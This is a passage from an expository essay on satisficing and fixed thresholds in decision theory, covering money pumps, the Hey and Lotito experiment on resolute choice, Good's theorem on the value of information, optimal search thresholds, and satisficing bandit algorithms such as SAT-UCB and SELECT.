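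If he follows his preference each week, he ends up at setting 1,000. Every week he compares the next setting with his current one, so his point of comparison moves up with him. A fixed threshold would stop this. If he decides at the start that $150,000 is enough, he will stop at setting 15. Quinn proposed this kind of solution, in which the person chooses an acceptable stopping point and keeps to it.

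The exact number is arbitrary, as the date of fixing was in the three-bundle example, and stopping at 14 or 16 would do just as well. When he reaches 15, he will still prefer 16, for the same reason he preferred 15 to 14. If he gives in because one more step is harmless, he will have an equally good reason to give in the following week, so he needs resolve or somebody to lock the dial.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the man should stop at some point, but they explain this differently. Bratman says that rational planners consider how they will look back on their plan at the end, and so avoid changes they will regret. White (2017) argues that the man can reason from a hypothetical plan, even if he never adopted one. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan at all. They compare him to someone who takes a break from writing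 a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents that person from finishing, but the person has to stop in time, and it does not matter whether the stopping point was chosen beforehand.

If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a fixed threshold is not strictly necessary even here. It is still useful, because the man has to stop when he would prefer to go on, and he cannot tell from how he feels that week that it is time to stop.

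### What people do in an experiment

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) studied 50 students at the University of York to find out how often people keep to a plan they no longer like. The *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published the study in 2009.

The students faced twelve decision problems, in three sets of four. In one problem, a student first chose between a lottery ticket and a chance to make a second choice. The ticket had a 25 per cent chance of paying £31 and otherwise paid £1. A student who turned it down had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second choice and otherwise got nothing. The second choice was between a sure £30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50.

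Looking ahead from the start, some people prefer to go for the £50, because the difference between a 20 per cent chance of £50 and a 25 per cent chance of £30 seems small. But when they face the second choice, they prefer the sure £30. A naive person with these preferences turns down the ticket, intending to go for the £50, but takes the £30 if the second choice comes up. This gives them a 25 per cent chance of £30 and otherwise nothing, which is £1 worse than the ticket in either case. A sophisticated person foresees this switch and takes the ticket. A resolute person turns down the ticket and goes for the £50 as planned.

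Hey and Lotito also asked the students to bid for the right to play each problem. The bids helped reveal what people expected of themselves, because a naive person values a problem as if they will carry out their plan, while a sophisticated person values it according to what they will really do. The students worked in groups of five and had fifteen minutes to practise and bid on each set. After they had played all twelve problems, a random draw picked one for auction. The highest bidder in the group paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 participation fee and received the outcome of that problem, while the other four kept their £20.

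When experimenters in such studies ask the same question twice, 25 to 35 per cent of the answers change, so Hey and Lotito used all 24 of a student's choices and bids to classify that student. They fitted a statistical model of each type to this data and picked the type that fitted best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. The distinction is meaningless for people who maximise expected utility, because their preferences do not reverse along the way. Among the 28 students who clearly did not maximise expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

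Hey and Lotito had expected resolve to be difficult, so the number of resolute students surprised them. A few years earlier, Etchart-Vincent had concluded from everyday life and the few existing experiments that people are rarely resolute. Hey and Lotito suggest that the fifteen minutes gave students time to work out a plan and see that they would do better by keeping to it.

Each label is only the best fit among three types, and some classifications were uncertain. One student, for example, had an estimated probability of 63 per cent of being naive, 31 per cent of being sophisticated and 6 per cent of being resolute. The students also had to keep to their plans for only a short time, and nobody tried to talk them out of it. Even so, about half of them failed to keep to their plans, and the results suggest that few people foresee a change of mind and guard against it. External binding has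 the same problem, because naive people do not expect to change their minds and so see no reason to pay a notary.

### Losses through indifference and long shots

If the agent keeps its threshold fixed, the proof shows that it will not go round in circles by making exchanges it strictly prefers. The proof does not show that those exchanges are good, and it does not apply to exchanges the agent is indifferent about. Both gaps matter if the threshold is strictly terminal, meaning that the agent cares only about its chance of reaching the threshold.

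If such an agent has a threshold of 90 and a sure 100, a trader can ask it for 10 as a gift, and by its own standard it has no reason to refuse. It can lose at most 10 this way, because it strictly prefers not to fall below 90.

A fixed threshold does not limit the agent's losses if the threshold is out of reach. Suppose the threshold is 200 and no option can yield more than 150. Every option then has zero chance of reaching the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between keeping its 100, doubling its effort to get 150, and giving everything away.

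A remote chance of success can leave the agent worse off than no chance at all. Suppose the threshold is 120, and the only way to reach it is a gamble that pays 120 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The sure 100 has no chance of success, so the agent strictly prefers the gamble and gives up 100 for something worth 1.20 on average. This exchange is consistent with the proof, since it raises the agent's chance of success and the agent will never want to swap back, but the trader profits on average from this single exchange.

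The obvious repair is to add the tie-breaker from the earlier examples, so that the agent prefers more money on average when the chances of success are equal. The ranking is still transitive because the agent orders options first by chance of success and then by average money, so the proof still holds.

| Situation | Agent that cares only about the threshold | Agent with the tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
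| Threshold 90, holds 100, trader asks for 10 | Indifferent | Refuses |
| Threshold 200, nothing on offer reaches it | Indifferent among all options | Takes the most money |
| Threshold 120, only a 1% gamble reaches it | Gives up the sure 100 | Gives up the sure 100 |

The tie-breaker solves the first two problems but not the third, where it doesn't apply because the chances are unequal. It also fails in the second if somebody offers the agent a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 200. The chances are then no longer all zero, so the agent will spend its whole 100 on the ticket.

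Gustafsson discusses such preferences as violations of Continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent that violates it in this way will pay a fixed amount for a chance of something better, however small the chance. A trader can therefore take the money with almost no risk of having to deliver anything. Gustafsson grants that this may be less clearly irrational than falling for an ordinary money pump, but still finds the case against it compelling.

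The same problem arises in reverse when the agent is almost certain to succeed. Suppose the threshold is 90 and the agent has a gamble that pays 1,000 with a probability of 99.99 per cent and 80 otherwise. Here too, the tie-breaker would not stop the agent from exchanging the gamble for a sure 90, and so giving up about 910 on average to remove a risk of one in ten thousand.

To avoid these exchanges, the agent has to weigh money against its chance of success even when the chances differ. For example, it could score each option as the probability of reaching 120 plus 0.001 for each unit of expected money. The sure 100 would score 0.1 and the 1 per cent gamble about 0.011, so the agent would keep its money. It would accept a gamble between 120 and nothing only if the chance of winning was above about 9 per cent. Because the scale is fixed, a trader still cannot lead the agent through a cycle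 of trades, but the agent no longer cares only about reaching 120.

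## What a fixed threshold costs when the goal is too easy or too hard

An agent with a fixed threshold cannot correct it if it turns out to be wrong. The main tool for working out the resulting loss is a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Good answered that more evidence leads to better decisions. If an agent can get information for free before it chooses, and its preferences stay the same, its expected utility is at least as high as if it had chosen at once. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of checking the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

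Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson proved this result in 1931, before Good did. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it.

An invented example shows how the proof works. An agent has a threshold of 120 and must choose between two gambles. Gamble A pays 140 if the stock market rises and 50 if it falls, while gamble B pays 140 if the market falls and 50 if it rises. The agent thinks the market has a 60 per cent chance of rising. It can first look at a free forecast, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether the market rises or falls. The table gives the probability that each forecast comes up and the chosen gamble then meets the threshold.

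| Choice | Forecast of a rise | Forecast of a fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| Gamble B | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| The better gamble after each forecast | 48% | 32% | 80% |

Without the forecast, the agent has to choose a single row, and its best chance of success is 60 per cent, with gamble A. With the forecast, it can choose A in one case and B in the other, so it gets the best entry in each column and its chance of success rises to 80 per cent.

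The proof is the same for any number of acts and forecasts. In every column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry in any given row. The sum of the best entries is therefore at least as large as the total of any row, including the row with the highest total. In symbols:

Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>a</sub> g(k, a) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> g(k, a)

Here g(k, a) is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act a given that result. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. If the forecast were right only 55 per cent of the time, gamble A would be the better choice after either forecast, and the agent would neither gain nor lose by looking at the forecast.

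The theorem is about averages, so information can still mislead the agent in a particular case. In the example, there is a 12 per cent chance that the forecast predicts a fall and the market rises. The agent then fails with gamble B, although it would have succeeded with A without the forecast. It still gains overall because there is a 32 per cent chance that the forecast predicts a fall and the market does fall.

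### An agent that only wants to reach its threshold

The agent in this example has a terminal threshold. Its utility is always 1 if it gets at least 120 and 0 otherwise, so Good's theorem applies. The agent uses the forecast to choose a gamble and has no reason to use it to change the threshold.

Suppose bad news cuts an agent's best chance of reaching its threshold of 120 to 5 per cent. If the agent lowered the threshold to 90, it would be more likely to reach the new threshold but no more likely to reach 120, which is all it wants now. By its own standard, the agent therefore loses nothing by keeping the threshold fixed.

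Someone who values money for its own sake may disagree with the agent and think it wasteful to give up a sure 115 for a 5 per cent chance of 120. More evidence about the market would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what is worth having.

By the same reasoning, an agent that also gives money a fixed weight can use all the evidence it gets without revising the threshold.

### When the threshold serves a further aim

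An agent with an instrumental threshold can lose by its own standard. Evidence may show that a different number would serve its further aim better, but an agent with a fixed threshold cannot act on it. Its expected loss is:

loss = E[max<sub>a</sub> V(a, world)] − max<sub>a</sub> E[V(a, world)]

Here a is a possible threshold, V(a, world) is the average result of using a in a given world, and E is the probability-weighted average over the worlds the agent considers possible. In the first term, the agent learns which world it is in and picks the best threshold for it, while in the second it picks one threshold in advance. The loss is never negative, by Good's theorem, and it is zero if the same threshold is best in every possible world.

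The formula assumes that the agent has chosen the best single threshold, so an agent that chooses a worse one loses more. It measures the loss relative to an agent with complete knowledge of the world. An agent that gets only partial evidence can recover at most this amount, and usually less.

### A search in three possible markets

To measure the loss, suppose an agent is selling something and each offer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and M. The agent pays 2 for each offer, can ask for as many as it likes, and accepts the first one that meets its threshold. Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives the best threshold for this kind of search.

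When the agent turns down an offer, it is back where it started, because the offers are independent and it cannot recover what it has already spent. Let V be the expected result of searching in the best possible way from that point. The agent should then accept any offer of at least V and refuse any lower one, so the best threshold is equal to the value of the search. At this threshold, the expected benefit of one more offer equals its cost:

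(chance that the offer exceeds V) × (average excess when it does) = 2

The chance that an offer exceeds V is (M − V)/M, and the average excess is (M − V)/2. Multiplying them gives (M − V)²/2M = 2, and therefore:

V = M − √(4M)

This holds as long as M is at least 4. If M is 100, the best threshold is 80. One offer in five is higher than 80, by 10 on average, so for an agent that could have 80 now, another offer is worth 2 on average, which is exactly what it costs.

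Being able to go back to an earlier offer would not help, because the agent turned that offer down for being below 80, and 80 is still the right threshold. As van Baal notes, the best threshold does not change during a search if the searcher knows the distribution of prices. Fixing the threshold in advance therefore becomes a problem only when the agent does not know M.

The value of any other threshold r, as long as it is between 0 and M, is easy to work out. The agent accepts offers between r and M, which average (M + r)/2. It accepts a share (M − r)/M of all offers, so it needs M/(M − r) of them on average and pays 2 for each:

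value of threshold r = (M + r)/2 − 2M/(M − r)

Now suppose M could be 81, 100 or 400, and the agent considers the three equally likely. The table compares the best threshold for each market with fixed thresholds of 80 and 70. The first column of results also gives the best threshold, since the result of using it equals the threshold itself.

| Highest possible offer (M) | Best threshold for that market | Fixed at 80 | Fixed at 70 |
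|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 63.0 | −81.5 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| 400 | 360.0 | 237.5 | 232.6 |
| Average | 167.7 | 78.7 | 123.9 |

A threshold of 80 works well if M is 100. If M is 81, only one offer in 81 is high enough, so the agent spends 162 on average searching and then sells for about 80.5. If M is 400, the agent usually accepts the first or second offer and gets 240 on average before costs. Holding out for at least 360 would have raised that average to 380 and the average search cost from 2.5 to 20.

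The best fixed threshold is about 70, which yields 123.9 on average. The agent could expect 167.7 if it knew the market before setting its threshold, so the loss in the formula is about 44. Fixing the threshold at 80 would lower the average by another 45, but that further loss comes from choosing the wrong threshold rather than from fixing one in advance.

The figure of 44 can be compared directly with the losses from money pumps. Suppose the agent can either fix its threshold at 70 or learn the market for free and then set the threshold. Suppose also that keeping the threshold open to revision exposes the agent to a trader. Fixing the threshold is better only if the agent expects to lose more than about 44 to the trader during the search. The agent lost 2 per round in the loop with the two client stories, so the trader would need about 22 rounds to take that much. This agent has a lot to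 learn, but one that has little to learn and faces a persistent trader should fix its threshold.

An agent that has to learn about the market from the offers themselves will gain less than 44, and its best policy may not be a single threshold. Suppose it has turned down two offers below 81 and the third is 75. The probability that M = 400 is now only about half a per cent. Even if the agent were told M at this point, it could expect only about 70 from searching further, so it should accept the 75. But if the third offer were 105, the agent would know that M is 400 and should refuse, because continuing is worth 360. In Rothschild's model, as van Baal describes it, a rational searcher has a single reservation price in many cases but not all.

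### Aiming too high and aiming too low

A threshold that is too high can cause unlimited losses. If M is 60, an agent with a threshold of 80 never receives an acceptable offer and keeps paying 2 for each new one. In Ferguson's chapter, a search that never ends has a value of minus infinity, so if the agent gives such a market any positive probability, the expected value of fixing its threshold at 80 is also minus infinity.

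Setting the threshold too low does limited damage. At worst, the agent accepts the first offer, which is worth M/2 − 2 on average. If M is 100, that average is 48, compared with 80 for the best threshold. If M is 400, it is 198, compared with 360.

This is why the best fixed threshold is closer to 63, the right threshold for the poorest market, than to about 168, the average of the three best thresholds. Any threshold of 81 or more risks an endless search. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the richest market, where an agent with a threshold of 70 gets 127 less than it could have, compared with about 2 less in each of the other two markets.

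Even a remote chance of a still poorer market lowers the best fixed threshold further. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that M is 60, and that the other three markets are equally likely. The best fixed threshold then falls from about 70 to 59.4, just low enough for the agent to eventually get an acceptable offer in the poorest market. The average result falls only from 123.9 to 121.3. A fixed threshold can therefore protect the agent from a hopeless search with little loss on average, but the agent is still likely to sell too early in a rich market.

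A time limit would also prevent the endless search. It would be a second rule that overrides the threshold, which is a simple form of escape clause.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Evidence can harm an agent that does not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. One condition, Skyrms points out, is that getting the information must not change the facts that matter to the decision. He gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up.

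The agent must also expect to handle the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner about to get a "mindworm" that will make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Another character draws the right conclusions but then always chooses the worst act. Both would do better to choose before they learn anything.

Skyrms shows that the theorem requires very little beyond this. The agent must trust its future beliefs, but it does not have to learn anything with certainty or know in advance what kind of evidence it will get. If it supposes that it will later give the market a 70 per cent chance of rising, it must, on that supposition, give it a 70 per cent chance now. Its possible future probabilities must therefore average out to its present one.

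A sales talk can easily break this condition. Suppose an agent thinks a gamble has an even chance of paying 140, but knows that after any talk by the trader it will put the chance at 80 per cent. Its future probability then averages 80 per cent rather than 50, so Good's theorem gives it no reason to listen. An honest forecast can also raise the agent's probability to 80 per cent, but only if a different forecast would have lowered it.

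The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates acts. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that such an agent may refuse free information. A transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The experimenter has put in the million only if a fairly reliable test predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000.

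In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the experimenter offers to let it look inside first, the agent declines. It knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. These objections do not affect the three markets, because the agent's choice of threshold there is not evidence of how high the offers go.

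### Learning by halves

Some agents respond too much or too little to evidence. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks whether more information can ever leave them worse off. In one example, an agent can do nothing and get 0, or take an action that gains 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one. The good state initially has a probability of 50 per cent, and the action is worth taking only if that probability rises above 60 per cent.

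An agent that overreacts to new evidence can end up worse off for having seen it. Suppose a signal raises the true probability of the good state to 56.25 per cent, but the agent raises its estimate to 62.5 per cent. It takes the action and loses 1.875 on average each time. Without the signal, it would not have acted.

An agent that underreacts to evidence is safer than one that overreacts. Suppose it moves its estimate only halfway from 50 per cent to the correct figure, much as a satisficer in the adjustment formula closes only part of the gap. It may miss an opportunity, but on average it never does worse than it would with no information. In related work, Whitmeyer and Konstantin von Beringe found that a hostile party can always exploit agents that overreact but never those that underreact.

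More detailed information can still hurt an agent that underreacts. Suppose that after a signal, the true probability of the good state is either 0 or 75 per cent. After the high signal, the agent's estimate is 62.5 per cent, so it correctly takes the action. It gains 5 on average over all signals. Suppose a better source then splits the high signal into two equally likely signals, after which the true probabilities are 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. The action is worth taking after both. But after the weaker one, the agent's estimate is 56.25 per cent, so it does nothing. Its average gain falls to about 4.6.

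Whitmeyer proves a general result about agents that distort the correct probabilities smoothly and in the same way whatever the source. If there are at least three possible states, more information can hurt any such agent unless it follows Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities, or never changes its beliefs. An agent that never changes its beliefs gains nothing from evidence but cannot be hurt by it, and the same is true of an agent that fixes its threshold and ignores all evidence about it. In the three markets, such an agent forgoes up to 44 for this safety. An agent that adjusts only partly could recover some of the 44, although it might sometimes do better with less detailed news.

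### Refusing information as a form of commitment

Information can also harm an agent that forms correct beliefs but changes what it wants. Wakker (1988) proves this in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* for agents that violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. This condition requires an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B to also prefer a chance of playing A to the same chance of playing B, when it would otherwise get the same fixed prize.

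Some people violate it in Hey and Lotito's problem. They plan to go for the £50 but prefer the sure £30 once the second choice comes up.

Suppose such a person must choose between the £30 and the £50 gamble before finding out whether the choice will count. They would choose the gamble, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of £50 overall. Somebody then offers to tell them first, for free, whether the choice will count. They know that if it does, they will take the £30. Accepting the information would therefore swap a 20 per cent chance of £50 for a 25 per cent chance of £30, which they like less at this point, so they refuse.

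Wakker's argument requires only that the person foresee their later choice and have no way to settle it now, even if they don't approve of it. Wakker recognises that people refuse information for other reasons, such as fear of bad news or a wish to avoid responsibility, but thinks a model should include these explicitly. Wakker thinks that, under a theory of rational choice, people should always welcome free information, and sees this as a reason to accept independence. Wakker concedes that the argument may look circular, and offers it partly as a proposal about what to demand of a decision theory.

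An agent with a moving threshold can face the same problem. Suppose its threshold is 90 and it has 100 to deposit in one of two banks. One bank will pay back 110 and the other 100, but the agent doesn't know which. A free report identifies the better bank, but it also describes a client who made 150, and the agent knows that reading this will raise its threshold to 120. Even 110 would then be below the threshold, so the agent would exchange its money for the trader's gamble.

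Either bank is certain to meet the agent's present threshold of 90, while the gamble meets it only half the time. The agent therefore refuses the report and picks a bank at random, for an average of 105. It gives up an expected 5 to avoid being tempted by the gamble.

Economists disagree about whether refusing free information is irrational. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised theories of ambiguity aversion, in which people dislike bets with unknown probabilities, partly because these theories allow such refusals. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent who refuses is weighing the value of information against the value of commitment. The agent would like to know more, but staying ignorant prevents it from making a later choice that it objects to now.

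The example with the two banks supports Siniscalchi's reading. If a notary offered, for a fee of 2, to bind the agent to whichever bank the report recommends, the agent would pay, read the report and finish with 108. It objects to what it would otherwise do after reading the report, not to the information itself. This explains why refusing the report is sensible for an agent whose threshold is going to move, but it does not show that the threshold ought to move when the agent reads about somebody else's success.

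Etchart-Vincent argues that an agent can violate independence without having this problem. The usual argument assumes that the agent considers only what still lies ahead and cares only about the overall probabilities of a multi-stage lottery. If either assumption is false, the agent can violate independence and still carry out its original plan. A resolute agent doesn't consider only what lies ahead, so it can read the report and still follow its plan to use the better bank. An agent whose threshold stays at 90 can simply read the report, and it also finishes with 110.

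## Learning algorithms whose target may be out of reach

The seller in the three markets stops searching after accepting one offer. Many agents instead choose repeatedly among the same options and learn about an option only by choosing it. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a company that runs a cloud service and tries one configuration after another. The company needs a configuration that completes at least 99 per cent of requests in time, not necessarily the best one.

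Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each option gives a random reward with a fixed average that the agent does not know. The agent has to try different options to find a good one, but each time it tries a poor option, it gives up the higher average reward of a better one. An agent with a fixed threshold has the further difficulty of not knowing at the start whether any option can reach it.

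### Two measures of loss

Researchers usually measure an agent's loss by its regret, which compares its choices with always choosing the best option. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below the threshold:

regret = Σ (best average − average of the chosen option)

satisficing regret = Σ max(threshold − average of the chosen option, 0)

Both sums run over all the agent's choices and use the options' true averages, so luck with individual rewards does not affect them. The table shows what one choice adds to each sum when there are four options.

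| Average of the chosen option | Regret | Satisficing regret, threshold 0.5 | Satisficing regret, threshold 0.7 | Satisficing regret, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent gets no credit for exceeding the threshold, so it cannot make up for an earlier shortfall. But the size of a shortfall matters, unlike in Simon's two-valued payoff, so an agent that minimises satisficing regret prefers a small shortfall to a large one. If the threshold is 1.0 and the best option averages 0.8, the agent's satisficing regret grows by at least 0.2 per choice, and it does best to find that option, as an ordinary optimiser would.

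If an agent knows nothing about the rewards in advance, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) proves that satisficing regret can stop growing if some option exceeds the threshold. The agent needs to find only one such option. Once it has tried that option often enough, the option's observed average is very unlikely to fall below the threshold again. Earlier work had claimed that satisficing regret must also grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues traced this error to a theorem about agents that have to find every option above the threshold.

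### A rule that never stops exploring

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a simple rule for choosing with a threshold. It gives each option a score and always picks the highest:

score = share of all trials so far × (observed average − threshold)

Suppose one option has succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and another in 3 of 5, for averages of 0.4 and 0.6. With the threshold at 0.7, their scores are −0.24 and −0.02, and the rule picks the second option. When every option falls short of the threshold, a small share of trials brings an option's negative score closer to zero, so the rule favours options it has rarely tried. With the threshold at 0.3, the scores are 0.08 and 0.06, and the rule picks the first option, which has been tried more often but has a lower average.

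The rule works well if the threshold lies between the averages of the best and second-best options. Multiplying all the scores by the total number of trials keeps their order, and each trial then changes the chosen option's score by the reward minus the threshold. The best option's score therefore tends to rise when the agent chooses it, while any other option's score tends to fall until the agent stops choosing it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, derived a finite limit on ordinary regret in this case. The derivation uses some approximations, but regret stayed below the limit in their simulations. They concede that giving the agent such a threshold is a type of "cheating", because the agent would not usually know the two best averages.

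If the threshold is above every average, an option's score tends to fall each time the agent chooses it. The agent keeps moving to whichever option has the least negative score, so the scores stay roughly equal in the long run. Each option then gets a share of the trials inversely proportional to its shortfall. In the example with four options and a threshold of 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the options get about 12, 16, 24 and 48 per cent of the trials. The agent earns about 0.62 per choice instead of the best option's 0.8, so its regret grows by about 0.18 per choice, even after it has learned all four averages accurately.

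Shinriki and colleagues tested this in simulations with eight options that paid either 1 or 0. They drew each option's chance of paying 1 at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With the threshold midway between the average payoffs of the two best options, the algorithm had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing algorithm. With the threshold fixed at 1.0, which is out of reach, its regret grew linearly. When the algorithm could lower the threshold in response to the results, it had lower regret than both the fixed 1.0 version and SAT-UCB+.

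Shinriki and colleagues consider endless exploration reasonable for an agent that insists on its threshold, but excessive for one that still wants high rewards when it cannot reach the threshold. The first agent has a terminal threshold in the strictest sense. An agent that cares how far it falls short is of the second kind, because ordinary and satisficing regret rank the options the same way when no option reaches the threshold.

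### How the adjustment works

The adjustment applies when even the best observed average is below the original threshold. Before each choice, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It finds the leader, the option with the highest observed average.
2. For each other option, it works out how well the results would fit if that option's true average were as high as the leader's. It computes the quantity *q* = exp(−*nD*), where *n* is the option's number of trials and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the option's observed success rate with the leader's. The value of *q* is close to 1 after a few trials with similar results, and close to 0 once there is strong evidence that the option is worse.
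3. It treats *q* as a target for how often to try the option relative to the leader. If *q* is 0.35, the option should get about 35 trials for every 100 of the leader.
4. It finds the threshold at which the option and the leader would have equal scores if their trials were in exactly this ratio. This threshold is the leader's average plus *q*/(1 − *q*) times the difference between the two averages.
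5. It takes the highest of these thresholds, one for each option other than the leader, and uses it for the next choice unless it is above the original threshold. In that case it uses the original.

For example, suppose there are two options. The leader's observed average is 0.8, the other option's is 0.6, and the original threshold is 1.0. The table shows how the threshold changes as evidence about the weaker option builds up, and roughly how many trials the leader gets before the rule returns to the weaker option.

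| Trials of the weaker option | Adjusted threshold | Leader's trials before a return, threshold fixed at 1.0 | Leader's trials before a return, threshold adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 20 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 100 | 9,400 |

After five trials, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.09, so the algorithm keeps the original 1.0. After 50 trials, there is good evidence that the weaker option is worse, and the adjusted threshold is only 0.001 above the leading option's average. The fixed rule keeps giving the weaker option a third of all trials, while the adjusted rule almost stops choosing it.

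The algorithm always starts from the original threshold rather than the last adjusted one, so the adjusted threshold can rise again if the evidence changes, but it cannot exceed the original. The adjustment depends only on each option's number of trials and observed average, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Unlike in the formula from Lewin and colleagues, the latest result gets no extra weight.

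The limit on regret that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derived does not carry over to the adjusted rule. The limit depends on each trial raising or lowering a score by a predictable average amount, but changing the threshold shifts every option's score at once. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi did extend their result to moving thresholds, provided the threshold eventually settles between the two best averages. The 2026 adjustment does not ensure this, because it always keeps the threshold above the best observed average, which may itself be above the best option's true average. The evidence that the adjustment helps is therefore experimental, and it comes only from rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed averages.

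### Keeping the threshold and changing the search

An agent can also cope with an unreachable threshold without revising it. Michel and colleagues designed an algorithm called SAT-UCB that uses upper confidence bounds. An option's upper confidence bound is its observed average plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. After trying each option once, SAT-UCB chooses as follows:

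- If any option's observed average is at or above the threshold, it picks one of those options.
- If none is, but some upper confidence bounds reach the threshold, it picks at random among the options that might still be good enough.
- If even the upper confidence bounds are all below the threshold, it picks the option with the highest bound, as a standard optimising algorithm called UCB1 does.

If some option exceeds the threshold, SAT-UCB's expected satisficing regret never exceeds a constant, however many choices it makes. If none does, its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, like that of UCB1. In experiments with 20 options and an unreachable threshold, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1, mainly because it explored more at random at the start.

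SAT-UCB is slow to rule out options just below the threshold. An option that falls short by 0.01 may need on the order of 10,000 trials, for a total loss of about 100. If the shortfall is 0.001, the total loss is about ten times larger. Where the options form a continuous range, such as all possible prices, some are always arbitrarily close to the threshold, so the guarantee no longer limits the total loss.

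To deal with this problem, Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm called SELECT, which they presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference. SELECT works in stages, each with three steps:

1. **Find a candidate.** SELECT runs an ordinary optimising algorithm for a while and picks one of its choices at random. If the optimiser has been doing well on average, the candidate is likely to be good too.
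2. **Sample it.** SELECT chooses the candidate a set number of times to get a reliable estimate of its average.
3. **Test it.** SELECT keeps choosing the candidate as long as its lower confidence bound, the observed average minus a margin for uncertainty, is at or above the threshold. When the bound falls below the threshold, a new and longer stage begins.

With a limited number of options, each stage searches and samples for four times as long as the one before, starting with four choices for each step. To pass the test, a candidate's average must exceed the threshold by a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. With the threshold at 0.7, a candidate that has averaged 0.8 over 1,024 trials fails, because the margin is about 0.16. After 4,096 trials the margin is about 0.09, and the same average passes. A candidate whose true average is even slightly below the threshold stays in the third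 step for, on average, no more than about one extra trial.

When some option exceeds the threshold, SELECT eventually finds one and becomes less and less likely to drop it. Its expected satisficing regret then stays below a constant that depends on how far the best option exceeds the threshold, not on how close the other options come to it. When the threshold is out of reach, candidates keep failing the test, so SELECT keeps the same threshold but returns to the optimising algorithm for longer and longer periods. Its regret then matches the known limit for that algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

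Feng and colleagues tested a version of SELECT on the four options with averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, repeating the experiment 5,000 times. With the threshold at 0.7, its satisficing regret hardly grew after about 2,500 choices. The version that used Thompson sampling, a common optimising algorithm, as its search step had the lowest satisficing regret of all the algorithms tested, while the satisficing regret of Thompson sampling on its own kept growing. With the threshold at 1.5, higher than any possible reward, the same version did about as well as Thompson sampling. A rival algorithm did badly at this threshold, with ordinary regret that grew linearly, even though it also had constant satisficing regret for reachable thresholds.

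The constant limit applies to the average loss over many runs, and a single run of SELECT can occasionally lose much more. Feng and colleagues therefore offer a variant, SELECT-LITE, that makes very large losses rarer but has a weaker limit on the average loss.

Other papers prove similar guarantees in more complicated settings. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner) covers problems in which each choice also affects the situation the agent faces next. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (Özyıldırım, Yaycı and colleagues, 2026) covers mobile networks that assign radio beams and data rates to many users at once. If the network cannot reach its target, the ordinary regret of the paper's algorithm grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of choices.

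These guarantees assume that the options' averages do not change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows that even one change at an unknown time generally makes satisficing regret grow logarithmically, even though some option exceeds the threshold both before and after the change. If the agent knew when the change would come, it could start again at that point and keep its regret constant. Without that knowledge, it has to decide whether a run of poor results is bad luck or a lasting decline. Constant regret is still possible if one option is always above the threshold and no option that meets the threshold later falls below it.

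### Why a low threshold is harder to notice

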